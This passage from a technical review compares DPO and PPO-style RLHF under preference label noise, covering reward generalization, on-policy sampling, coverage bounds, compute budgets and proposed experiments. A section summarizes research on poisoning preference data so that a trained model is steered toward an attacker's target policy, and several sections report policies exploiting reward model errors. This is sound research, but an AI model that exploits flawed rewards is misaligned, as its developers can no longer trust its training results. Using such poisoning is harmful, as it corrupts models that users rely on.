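$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h(\bar y),\; h(y_w) - h(y_l) \big\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the internal representation, η is the learning rate, and $g$ is the weight that both losses give to pairs ranked contrary to their label. The score rises if the new response's representation is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so the effect of training on a pair carries over to paraphrases of its responses.

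For an implicit reward, the effect also depends on which tokens the responses share. Training on a token in one response generally raises the probability of the same token in the other, but it can lower the probability of different tokens that would be plausible in the same place, because they compete for probability. Training the policy to prefer "I agree" can therefore make "that's my view too" less likely, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

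In a simple experiment, Razin and colleagues found an extreme gap between explicit reward models and implicit rewards. They trained four models of about a billion parameters each to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrased responses, the explicit reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

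The effect was smaller on realistic data. These are average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained with three seeds:

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, general chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, general chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback, general chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
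| RewardMATH, math problems | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH, math problems | Math in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH, math problems | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward model handled new wording far better, but the implicit reward was 10 points ahead on math and code after training on general chat. The evidence therefore supports the claim that explicit reward models generalize better to responses that mean the same thing in different words, but not that they generalize better overall.

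Razin and colleagues changed the test responses, not the training labels, but their explanation suggests how a reward model could average out wrong labels. As in the earlier majority-vote example, wrong labels average out better when a scorer can combine more similar pairs. A scorer that groups paraphrases together can combine more pairs than one that groups only pairs with similar wording. This would fit Kong and colleagues' finding that their reward model averaged out many more wrong labels than their DPO policy did.

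The same property could make consistent errors worse. If labelers wrongly favor confident answers, an explicit reward model may apply that mistake to every confident answer, however it is worded, while an implicit reward may confine more of the mistake to particular phrases. To test this, an experimenter could train both on labels with random flips and on labels with a consistent bias, keeping the overall error rate the same, and then measure their accuracy on paraphrases.

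### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

The 3% average accuracy drop that Lin and colleagues found for implicit rewards comes from tests on datasets other than the one used for training. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three preference datasets, then tested each trained model on its own dataset and on five others.

Averaged over the nine combinations, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model were almost equally accurate on their own dataset, at 76.7% and 76.6%. The explicit reward model was more accurate only on the other datasets, where it scored 66.3% against 63.5% for the implicit reward and was ahead in all nine combinations.

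Lin and colleagues tuned the scorers separately. They tried several learning rates and training lengths for each, plus several values of β for DPO, and chose the settings with the best validation accuracy on UltraFeedback. The reward model did best with one epoch and DPO with two. Tuning them separately makes the comparison fairer than using identical settings, but they chose the settings for the original labels. If some labels are flipped, DPO could memorize more of the errors in its second epoch, so a noise experiment that kept these settings could make the implicit reward look worse than it would after retuning.

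They also trained a policy with each scorer, keeping the rest of the setup the same. Starting from a DPO-trained Gemma-2B, they ran two rounds in which the policy generated eight responses to each prompt, the scorer picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. On a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's and adjusts for length, the policy's win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

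This is close to the comparison between arms D and F, except that the policy updates its responses between rounds rather than continuously. It suggests that the reward model contributes nearly 3 points without added noise, though Lin and colleagues report only one result for each scorer, with no spread across seeds. They didn't flip labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would grow or shrink as labels got worse.

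The two studies also had opposite results on reasoning questions. After training on UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B scored 83% on them with an explicit reward and 72% with an implicit one. Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward 10 points ahead on math and code. The studies used different models, settings and test questions, any of which could explain the disagreement. A gap between explicit and implicit rewards on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how they compare in general.

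### When errors push toward a target

Unlike random flips, some corrupted labels all push a model toward the same behavior. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case mathematically. An attacker chooses a target policy and adds as few preference pairs as possible to bring the trained model close to it. The more pairs the attacker needs, the more resistant the method is.

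The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs depends on β and the gap between the target and reference policies for RLHF with a KL penalty, and on the size of both policies' parameters for DPO. Nika and colleagues conclude that the further the target policy is from the reference policy, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference, compared with RLHF. Neither method is more resistant in every case, and a separate reward model can be a disadvantage when an attacker wants a large change in behavior.

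Part of this difference may come from how they set up the two losses. They add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2$ to the reward model's loss, where ω is its weights, and a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$ to DPO's, where θ is the policy's parameters. If both models use the same features, the weights of the implicit reward are $\omega = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so DPO's penalty equals

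$$\frac{\lambda}{2\beta^2}\,\|\omega\|^2$$

With the same λ and β = 0.1, DPO gets a penalty 100 times as strong for the same scores. That would hold DPO near the reference policy whether or not it has a reward model. The standard DPO loss doesn't include this penalty.

The analysis also assumes an attacker who knows the whole training setup and can write a pair of responses with any chosen difference in features. It covers only simple models with linear rewards, and the attacker adds new pairs rather than flipping the labels on existing ones. For label noise, it suggests that the effect of consistent errors may depend on how far the policy has to move to follow them, as when mistaken labels favor very long answers and the reference policy writes short ones. An experimenter can check this by making the same kind of error favor a behavior that is common in one condition and rare in another.

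### The test to ask for

An experiment to measure what the reward model contributes should keep the preference pairs and base model the same and change only the scorer. Razin and colleagues already used this design with unflipped labels. Extending it to label noise requires retraining both scorers on a copy of the dataset with some labels flipped and measuring how much accuracy each one loses.

The test responses should come from at least three sources: held-out pairs from the training dataset, paraphrases of those pairs, and text the policy writes during training. The held-out pairs show whether the scorer has averaged out the wrong labels, and the paraphrases show whether it has learned more than particular phrases. The policy's own text matters most for PPO, because the reward model has to score it during training.

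The test set needs to be large. With 2,000 independent pairs and accuracies near 70%, the difference between the two scorers' accuracy losses has a standard error of about 2 points, which is too large to detect a 3-point difference reliably.

It would also help to include a model that is asked whether a response is good and scores it by the probability of "Yes". This kind of scorer has no added linear layer, and Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also hold for it. If it is as robust to flipped labels as the standard reward model, the advantage probably comes from taking the response as input rather than from the extra layer.

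Better rankings still have to lead to better text, which arms D and F can test. To leave out on-policy training as well, the policy can learn from existing pairs by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) + \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $r_\phi$ is the frozen scorer and $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of the policy in training. Matching score gaps in this way is the idea behind reward model distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024 for training a policy offline, and Shi and colleagues used the same loss on newly written responses in place of PPO.

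Each policy should be trained twice, once with a scorer trained on clean labels and once with a scorer trained on noisy labels. If noise lowers performance less with the explicit reward model than with the implicit reward, the choice of scorer explains the difference. If noise lowers performance equally with both, but still lowers it less for PPO than for plain DPO, another part of the pipeline explains that gap.

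## Measuring what on-policy sampling contributes

If changing the scorer doesn't explain why label noise hurts PPO less than DPO, the next possible explanation is the source of the training responses. PPO samples them from the current policy, while standard DPO takes them from a fixed dataset.

The distinction between on-policy and off-policy training is easy to confuse with the one between online and offline training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls training on-policy if the model learns from its own responses and off-policy if the responses come from elsewhere. "Online" and "offline" usually describe whether new data keep arriving during training. Arm C of the grid, for example, is offline but starts on-policy because the starting policy generated the response pairs. It becomes less on-policy with every update.

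### One loss with old and new responses

Tang and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison. They trained policies online and offline with the same loss, IPO, which up to a constant factor is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO always gains something by widening the gap between two responses, but IPO has a target. At β = 0.1, it stops pushing once the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are about 148 times what they were under the reference policy. (This is the loss in the paper's appendix. The main text has β/2 as the target, which would reverse the effect of β.)

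The experiment covered four datasets: summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and Chat Arena, in which people compare the answers of two chatbots. Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter gold judge on the original human labels, then used it to relabel every training pair. They trained a 770-million-parameter offline policy directly on these pairs. For the online policy, which was the same size, they first trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs. At each step, the online policy generated two new responses per prompt, and the preference model labeled one as preferred.

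Both policies therefore depended on the same gold labels. In most reinforcement learning, the online learner has an advantage because it receives the true reward for whatever it tries. Here its rewards came only from a model of the offline data.

Tang and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting policy, and in both conditions the win rate rose and then fell. The fall is called over-optimization because the policy keeps improving on the training objective while its win rate under the gold judge drops. On all four datasets, the online policies still generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak, though the difference in peaks was small on Chat Arena and harmless dialogue.

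Careless tuning of the offline method is an unlikely explanation. Tang and colleagues varied its learning rate, β and training length, but ran the online method with one group of settings that earlier work had tuned on the summarization task. They didn't equalize compute, so the online method also benefited from the extra compute used to generate text and train an additional model.

Plotting win rate against KL divergence from the reference policy would be useful in a noise experiment too. Flipped labels shrink the gaps between scores, so a policy trained on them may end up closer to the reference policy. Comparing only the final checkpoints then mixes how far the policy moved with whether it moved in a good direction. With a curve for each flip rate, the experimenter can compare win rates at the same KL divergence.

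### The same pairs in random order

Online training covers a much wider range of responses than a fixed dataset does, which might be the whole explanation. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair generated during an online run, along with the preference model's labels. The run generated 32 pairs per step for 4,000 steps, or 128,000 pairs in total.

Training an offline policy on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run. When Tang and colleagues checked this, the training statistics matched to within about 0.1% for most of the run. They then shuffled the pairs and trained again. This offline policy had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online policy, but it closed little of the gap on three of the four datasets. It came close to the online result on the fourth, Chat Arena.

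This result counts against attributing PPO's advantages to the reward model. The shuffled pairs kept the preference model's labels, along with whatever smoothing the model provided, yet most of the online advantage disappeared. Shuffling meant that the pairs no longer matched the policy's stage of training, and a comparison between two late-stage responses is little help to a policy that can't write either of them yet. However, the gold labels had no added noise, so the preference model had few errors to smooth out. Its labels might have mattered more if 40% of the gold labels had been flipped.

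Mildly shuffling the order did not reduce performance, though heavier shuffling did. An experimenter may therefore be able to save compute in arm D by generating responses in batches rather than at every step.

Two other results suggest that timing matters less in some settings. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The gap between shuffled and online training also narrowed on two of three tasks when they used larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters. Timing may matter even less for current models, which are often far larger.

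### Better responses and better classifiers

Tang and colleagues tested whether the offline policy just needed better examples. They used their finished online policies, which had high win rates, to generate both responses in every pair, and the gold judge labeled the pairs. The offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting policy, and its win rate stayed low.

Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Pairing the starting policy's responses with responses from step 800 of an online run worked better than pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000, although the second dataset contained better writing. The original dataset was also hard to beat, probably because the starting policy had been fine-tuned on its responses.

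Using responses from a much stronger model in a noisy dataset can put DPO at a disadvantage even before anyone flips a label, although the responses may seem like an improvement. This is another reason to include a clean-label condition.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the online advantage came from more accurate scoring. The preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, while offline policies used as classifiers peaked at about 70%. This comparison favors a separate scorer, but the preference model takes both responses as input together, whereas a standard reward model scores each one alone.

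Classification accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the generated text. Among the offline policies, better classifiers didn't reliably have higher win rates. The online policies wrote the best responses even though their accuracy on the original pairs was the lowest, at around 50% or slightly below. Their training pairs kept changing, so they never had to learn to classify a fixed set.

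The preference models became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data. They generally remained better than the policies at judging the new responses, but their decline could partly explain why online training eventually over-optimized. An experiment with flipped labels should track this accuracy, because a preference model trained on those labels may start out less accurate and also deteriorate sooner.

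### When fresh responses help

The benefit of on-policy sampling depends on where the good responses are. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed this with artificial preferences about length. They trained a reward model on the preferences, then varied how many responses the policy generated before each round of updates. Smaller batches kept the training responses closer to the current policy.

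In one task, shorter responses were always better, and the starting policy rarely produced very short ones. PPO learned faster and performed better when it trained on responses sampled more recently from the policy. In another task, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the starting policy already produced often, and the recency of the samples made almost no difference. Recency had the largest effect when 95% of the responses in the preference data were shortened, which made the data unlike the policy's own output.

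Reusing responses was less harmful than using stale ones. PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, probably because clipping limits the influence of responses that the policy has moved away from.

Tajwar and colleagues also separated the effect of sampling from that of what they call the negative gradient, meaning updates that actively make some responses less likely. DPO and PPO both have it, but fine-tuning on chosen responses alone does not. When the best responses were rare, DPO beat fine-tuning on chosen responses even without new samples. New samples helped further, and on-policy DPO did better than PPO on both tasks in which the best responses were rare. When the best length was already common, all the methods did about equally well.

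A noise experiment on a single dataset could therefore find a large sampling effect or none, depending on how often the starting policy already writes good responses. The experimenter can measure this in advance by having the gold judge score a few hundred of the starting policy's responses and counting how many score near the top of the scale.

### Responses that no pair covers

DPO can also go wrong on responses that don't appear in the data. Xu and colleagues give a minimal example with three responses and one preference pair:

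| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Label | Chosen | Rejected | Not in the data |
| A policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for responses 1 and 2, the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$$

The loss is at its minimum whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. It doesn't restrict response 3, so a policy that writes response 3 90% of the time can have the same loss as one that always writes response 1. PPO can't reach such a policy, because putting any probability on a response that the reference policy never writes makes the KL penalty infinite.

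The example shows what the loss permits, but training may not produce that result. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts and eight responses, and DPO did move probability to uncovered responses, in one case raising it from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some uncovered responses too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them.

Reversing the label in the three-response example makes PPO write response 2, the wrong one, every time. The KL penalty keeps the policy away from text that the reference policy wouldn't write, but it can't detect a wrong label when both responses are ordinary.

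Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn the point about missing responses into a general result. They measure coverage by a number $C$, the largest factor by which a policy can make any response more likely than the reference policy does. Let ε_r be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. Up to constants, each method's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

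$$C\,\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$$

$C$ has to cover every policy that training could produce for DPO, but only those within a certain KL divergence of the reference for PPO-style RLHF. $C$ is therefore never larger for PPO-style RLHF than for DPO, and it can be much smaller.

The KL divergence from the reference policy is limited in RLHF because the trained policy must do at least as well as the reference policy on the penalized objective. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, moving away from the reference policy can raise the reward by at most 2R, so the KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. With scores between −3 and 3 and β = 0.1, the limit is 60, which is loose but finite. DPO has no such limit because it doesn't measure the divergence on the policy's own text.

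The proof depends on bounded scores. A standard reward model's scores are unbounded, but Song and colleagues point out that developers often clip or normalize rewards during PPO. That protection comes from the training code, so a team could leave it out.

These formulas also suggest how sampling might affect robustness. Suppose label noise raises ε_r from 0.01 to 0.04, and $C$ is 5 for RLHF and 50 for DPO. The limit on the shortfall rises by 0.5 for RLHF and by 5 for DPO. The same scoring error could therefore add ten times as much to DPO's shortfall, even if both methods learned equally well from the labels. However, these are worst-case limits, and the actual shortfalls could be small and similar.

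### Adding only the KL penalty

Song and colleagues also built hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), a method that uses on-policy sampling without the new feedback that usually comes with it. HyPO trains on the original pairs with the DPO loss, but it also generates new responses and uses them to apply a KL penalty. It has no reward model, and nobody labels the new responses.

They tested it on summarization with two sizes of the Pythia language model and three seeds:

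| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on text sampled from the current policy, had a win rate 4 to 6 points higher than DPO's and kept the policy closer to its starting point. It also limited the drift over five epochs of training, long enough for DPO to overfit its preference pairs. HyPO still did worse than PPO did in earlier work with a similar setup.

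HyPO would make a useful seventh arm. If it loses less performance than DPO when labels are flipped, a reward model can't be the reason, because neither method has one.

### Distribution shift on a safety dataset

Xu and colleagues found that the starting policy had a large effect in a more realistic setting. They trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and safety, from two starting policies. The first was trained on Alpaca, a different dataset, so its responses didn't resemble the preference data. They made the second by fine-tuning the first further on safe responses from SafeRLHF.

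| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca starting policy, no preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca policy | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after the extra fine-tuning | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca policy | 99.5% | 1.69 |
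| PPO after the extra fine-tuning | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The extra fine-tuning raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points without changing the preference labels. PPO's rose by only 0.1 points, but it had almost no room to improve. Someone who saw only DPO's result before the extra fine-tuning could easily have attributed its lower safety rate to bad labels.

In iterative DPO, the fine-tuned policy generated new responses, a reward model labeled them, and the process repeated from the updated policy. The first round, which resembles arm C, raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 86.7%. It changed both the responses and the labels, so we can't tell which helped. Later rounds matched PPO on safety, but the responses remained much less helpful.

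On general dialogue, iterative DPO recovered about 63% of PPO's lead over plain DPO, as scored by a separate reward model. On programming problems, it failed to improve the model, even though test cases provided nearly perfect labels. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory problems within five attempts before training, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. Some of the pairs used for iterative DPO weren't on-policy, because Xu and colleagues used solutions from the dataset when the model couldn't find a correct one. They had also tuned PPO's settings extensively, so PPO's lead isn't purely an effect of sampling or of the loss.

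### From performance to robustness

None of these experiments flipped labels at a known rate. Xu and colleagues describe some SafeRLHF pairs as noisy, such as those in which both responses are unsafe, but these pairs were already in the dataset. The four studies show that on-policy sampling often improves performance. It would be an inference to say that it also reduces the damage from wrong labels, and there are plausible arguments for and against that.

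On-policy sampling may limit the effect of label noise. A wrong label in a DPO dataset keeps affecting the policy throughout training, even after the policy has stopped generating anything like either response. Online training instead compares responses sampled from the current policy. If a wrong label pushes the policy toward strange text, the KL penalty rises as soon as that text appears in the samples.

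On-policy sampling may not protect against label noise, because a reward model can turn label flips into lasting errors. Suppose some flipped labels favor responses that open with a compliment, and the reward model overrates these responses by 0.5. If the starting policy opens with a compliment 1% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{5}$, or about 148, and opens with one 60% of the time. Generating more responses won't fix this, because the reward model overrates every response that opens with a compliment.

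An implicit reward with the same error would lead to the same 60% in the ideal case. In practice, the methods differ in how they encounter errors on responses outside the dataset. If one response in 10,000 has a quirk that the reward model overrates, a PPO run that generates 100,000 responses will come across it about ten times and reinforce it each time. DPO doesn't search for such responses, although it can still drift toward them.

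### Over-optimizing a noisy reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) shows this problem with label noise added. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and flipped 25% of its labels to match typical disagreement between human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on these labels for five epochs, then used them either to optimize a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO or to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses.

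In this experiment, PPO with a single noisy reward model over-optimized unless the KL penalty was strong. Preventing over-optimization required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

Coste and colleagues then trained five reward models on the same labels, with different random seeds, and combined their scores. One version used the lowest of the five scores, and another subtracted a penalty when the scores differed. With either version, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimization with no noticeable loss of performance. For best-of-n selection, combining the models improved the final score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

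The larger gain with noisy labels suggests that much of the damage came from errors specific to one training run, since all five models had seen the same flipped labels. Disagreement among the models also supports this explanation. It started much higher with noisy labels and grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when PPO maximized the average score. PPO was moving the policy toward responses on which the models disagreed, so at least one model had to be wrong about them. Disagreement grew by only about 20% when the training penalized it.

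The experiment shows that sampling from the current policy doesn't make a single noisy reward model safe, but it can't settle the comparison with DPO because it didn't include DPO. It also gives experimenters an easy test, which is to run arm E with one reward model and with five. If using five greatly reduces the robustness loss, errors particular to one network were causing much of the damage, since errors that all five learned from the labels would remain.

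### Fresh flips and fixed errors

Recent results from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) seem more reassuring. In RLVR, a program checks each response, for example by comparing a math answer with the correct one, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when these checks go wrong. In one of them, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still reached 72.0% on a math benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips.

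It would be a mistake to conclude that PPO can therefore tolerate 40% wrong preference labels. Suppose each reward $r$, either 0 or 1, flips independently with probability ε every time the policy produces a response. After $n$ samples of that response, the average reward has

$$\text{mean}=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,r,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

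At ε = 0.4, a correct response averages 0.6 and an incorrect one 0.4. The difference is hard to see in ten samples of each but obvious in a thousand, because new samples bring new flips and the random variation averages out.

In PPO-style RLHF, the flips happen once, before the reward model is trained. Afterward, the score of a response is

$$r_\phi(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+e(x,y)$$

where $e$ is an error that stays the same however often the policy writes $y$. Wrong labels can still average out while the reward model trains, but sampling from the policy afterward adds no new labels.

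The RLVR studies show how much this difference can matter:

| Error in the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Random flips for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on math, against 75.9% without flips |
| Random flips for 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Training collapsed |
| Random flips for 10% of individual responses | 3.0 to 4.7 points lost |
| Wrongly rewards responses that contain "python" | 0.6% on arithmetic, against 85.6% without the error |
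| Wrongly rewards responses that open with "Certainly" | Stuck at 64.3% on arithmetic |

The last two rows come from a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues. Once the policy learned that a particular word earned a reward, solving the problem brought little further reward. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, because the word no longer gave a large enough advantage. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

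Even independent flips aren't harmless. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes them mathematically, and Gupta and Joshi summarize the result in terms of

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong responses that get a reward and ρ⁻ the share of correct ones that don't. Learning slows in proportion to $J$, stops at zero and goes backward below it. With equal error rates, $J$ is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which flips weaken a preference label. Llama's collapse at a 30% flip rate, where $J$ is still 0.4, shows that real training can be more fragile than the theory predicts.

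### Wrong answers that stay wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026) doubt that random flips are a realistic model even for RLVR. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, they argue that a checking program is deterministic, so a question with a wrong reference answer gives the wrong reward every time. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on questions whose reference answers were all mistakes by the same model. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training that rewarded only correct formatting.

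Earlier work reported much smaller losses with answers that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of those answers were either correct or impossible to confirm as wrong, because the original reference omitted a valid solution or the checker did not match an equivalent form. Random flips in a preference dataset likewise correct some labels that were already wrong.

With half of the reference answers wrong, the loss was a little over 3 points, close to the 3.8 points that Lv and colleagues found with 40% random flips. But a wrong reference answer removes less of the signal than a flipped reward does. Correct responses go unrewarded, but most incorrect responses still get nothing because they don't match the particular mistake in the reference. With half of the references wrong, $J$ is therefore somewhat below 0.5, compared with 0.2 for 40% random flips. The fixed errors caused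 a similar loss while removing less of the signal, which fits the idea that they are worse, though the two studies used different models and training setups.

The policy also earned far more reward on the wrong answers than might be expected, because they were mistakes it already tended to make. Preference training could have a similar problem if the labels favor the starting policy's flaws. The KL penalty would do little to prevent this, since the policy wouldn't have to move far from where it started.

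### Separating fixed errors from random ones

Running arm D, online DPO, with two kinds of scorer can test the two arguments about sampling. One scorer is the usual reward model trained on flipped labels. The other is a reward model trained on clean labels, but each time it compares two responses, its choice may be reversed at random.

The two scorers should start with the same error rate. Suppose that, on pairs written by the starting policy, the gold judge disagrees with the noisy reward model 25% of the time and with the clean one 15% of the time. If $f$ is the share of the clean model's choices to reverse, then

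$$0.15(1-f)+0.85f=0.25$$

and $f$ is about 14%. Both policies then begin with equally unreliable labels, but only one has to learn from errors that repeat.

If the two policies do equally well throughout training, the amount of noise matters more than whether it is fixed. If the policy with the noisy reward model falls behind as its KL divergence grows, it is probably exploiting repeated errors. The clean model also makes some fixed errors, so the comparison measures only the extra harm from errors caused by the flipped labels.

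Comparing plain DPO with HyPO on the same flipped-label pairs tests the other argument, that applying the KL penalty to text sampled from the current policy limits the damage from label noise. Together, these runs could show that sampling helps early in training, when the reward model is still reliable on the policy's responses, and hurts later. Detecting that change requires several checkpoints per arm, each reported with the policy's win rate under the gold judge and the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses.

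## Accounting for extra compute, prompts and model size

Besides sampling from its current policy, PPO usually has more compute than plain DPO, and sometimes extra prompts and a larger reward model. These advantages explain a difference in robustness only if they help more when labels are flipped than when they are clean, so an experimenter has to test each one in both conditions.

### A compute budget for each pipeline

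Compute estimates usually count arithmetic operations. Passing a token through a network with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations. Training on the token takes about $6N$, because the backward pass that calculates the update takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses these figures for every stage of training.

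DPO costs about $8N$ per response token: $6N$ to train the policy and $2N$ to get the reference policy's probability. If the reward model and value model are the same size as the policy, PPO costs about $20N$ per generated token:

| Step | Operations per generated token |
|---|---|
| Generate the token | $2N$ |
| Get the reference policy's probability | $2N$ |
| Score with the reward model | $2N$ |
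| Predict the reward with the value model | $2N$ |
| Update the policy | $6N$ |
| Update the value model | $6N$ |

Training the reward model beforehand takes another $6N$ per response token in the labeled pairs. Each extra update pass over the same batch adds $12N$, so PPO with four passes uses about $56N$ per generated token. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which tests a version of PPO that takes its rewards from the value model, also counts a separate $2N$ pass to recalculate the policy's probabilities before each update. Including that pass here would raise the total for one-pass PPO from $20N$ to $22N$.

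Suppose a dataset has 60,000 pairs and each response has 300 tokens, which makes 36 million response tokens. One epoch of DPO takes 288 million × $N$ operations, and one epoch of reward model training takes 216 million × $N$. If PPO generates one 300-token response to each prompt, it adds 360 million × $N$, for a total of 576 million × $N$, twice as much as DPO.

More generally, let $D$ be the number of response tokens in the labeled pairs, $G$ the number of generated tokens, and $E_r$ and $E_d$ the epochs of reward model and DPO training. The ratio of PPO-style RLHF to DPO is

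$$\frac{6E_rD+20G}{8E_dD}$$

These are the totals for several arms, including reward model training wherever an arm needs it:

| Training run | Operations | With 7 billion parameters | Relative to one epoch of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, one epoch | 288 million × $N$ | $2.0\times10^{18}$ | 1 |
| Plain DPO, two epochs | 576 million × $N$ | $4.0\times10^{18}$ | 2 |
| Relabeled DPO, one epoch | 576 million × $N$ | $4.0\times10^{18}$ | 2 |
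| Online DPO, two responses per prompt | 648 million × $N$ | $4.5\times10^{18}$ | 2.25 |
| PPO, one response per prompt | 576 million × $N$ | $4.0\times10^{18}$ | 2 |
| PPO, four responses per prompt | 1,656 million × $N$ | $11.6\times10^{18}$ | 5.75 |

The estimate omits prompt tokens, padding, evaluation, all tuning runs, and the part of attention that takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. It also doesn't account for shortcuts, such as saving the reference policy's probabilities after the first epoch of DPO. Some PPO recipes train the value model before the main run, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) puts that step at 14% of the total compute for one.

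### Giving DPO the same compute

Training DPO for a second epoch is the obvious way to equalize compute, but it also trains the policy on every wrong label twice. In the reliability-weighting experiment described earlier, flipped labels lowered DPO's performance by about 4 points more after two epochs than after one. Adding epochs to match compute can therefore create the weakness that is then attributed to DPO.

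Relabeled DPO (arm B) is a better use of the compute. In the example, training the reward model takes 216 million × $N$, scoring the pairs takes 72 million × $N$, and DPO takes 288 million × $N$. The total is the same as for PPO with one response per prompt, and both methods use the same reward model. If flipped labels still hurt PPO less than relabeled DPO, neither the amount of compute nor access to a reward model is enough to explain the difference.

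In practice, relabeling may take less compute than the estimate suggests. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024) reports 2 hours 26 minutes to train a reward model on a dialogue dataset, 27 minutes to score the data, and 6 hours 56 minutes for DPO. Training the reward model and scoring the data therefore added 42% to DPO's training time, compared with 100% in the estimate.

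The number of updates usually increases with the number of generated responses. PPO with four responses per prompt makes about four times as many updates as PPO with one, each on new text, which might reduce the effect of any one wrong label. Online DPO can use the same number of responses and updates as PPO, so it is a fairer comparison than plain DPO with more epochs.

### Unlabeled prompts

Extra prompts can produce an effect that looks like smoothing. A reward model may memorize some of the flipped labels. When PPO reuses the labeled prompts, some of its new responses resemble the mislabeled ones, and the reward model scores them wrongly in the same way. On a prompt that had no label, the reward model's score has to come from what it learned from other pairs. Plain DPO can't avoid memorized errors this way, because every prompt it trains on has a label that may be wrong.

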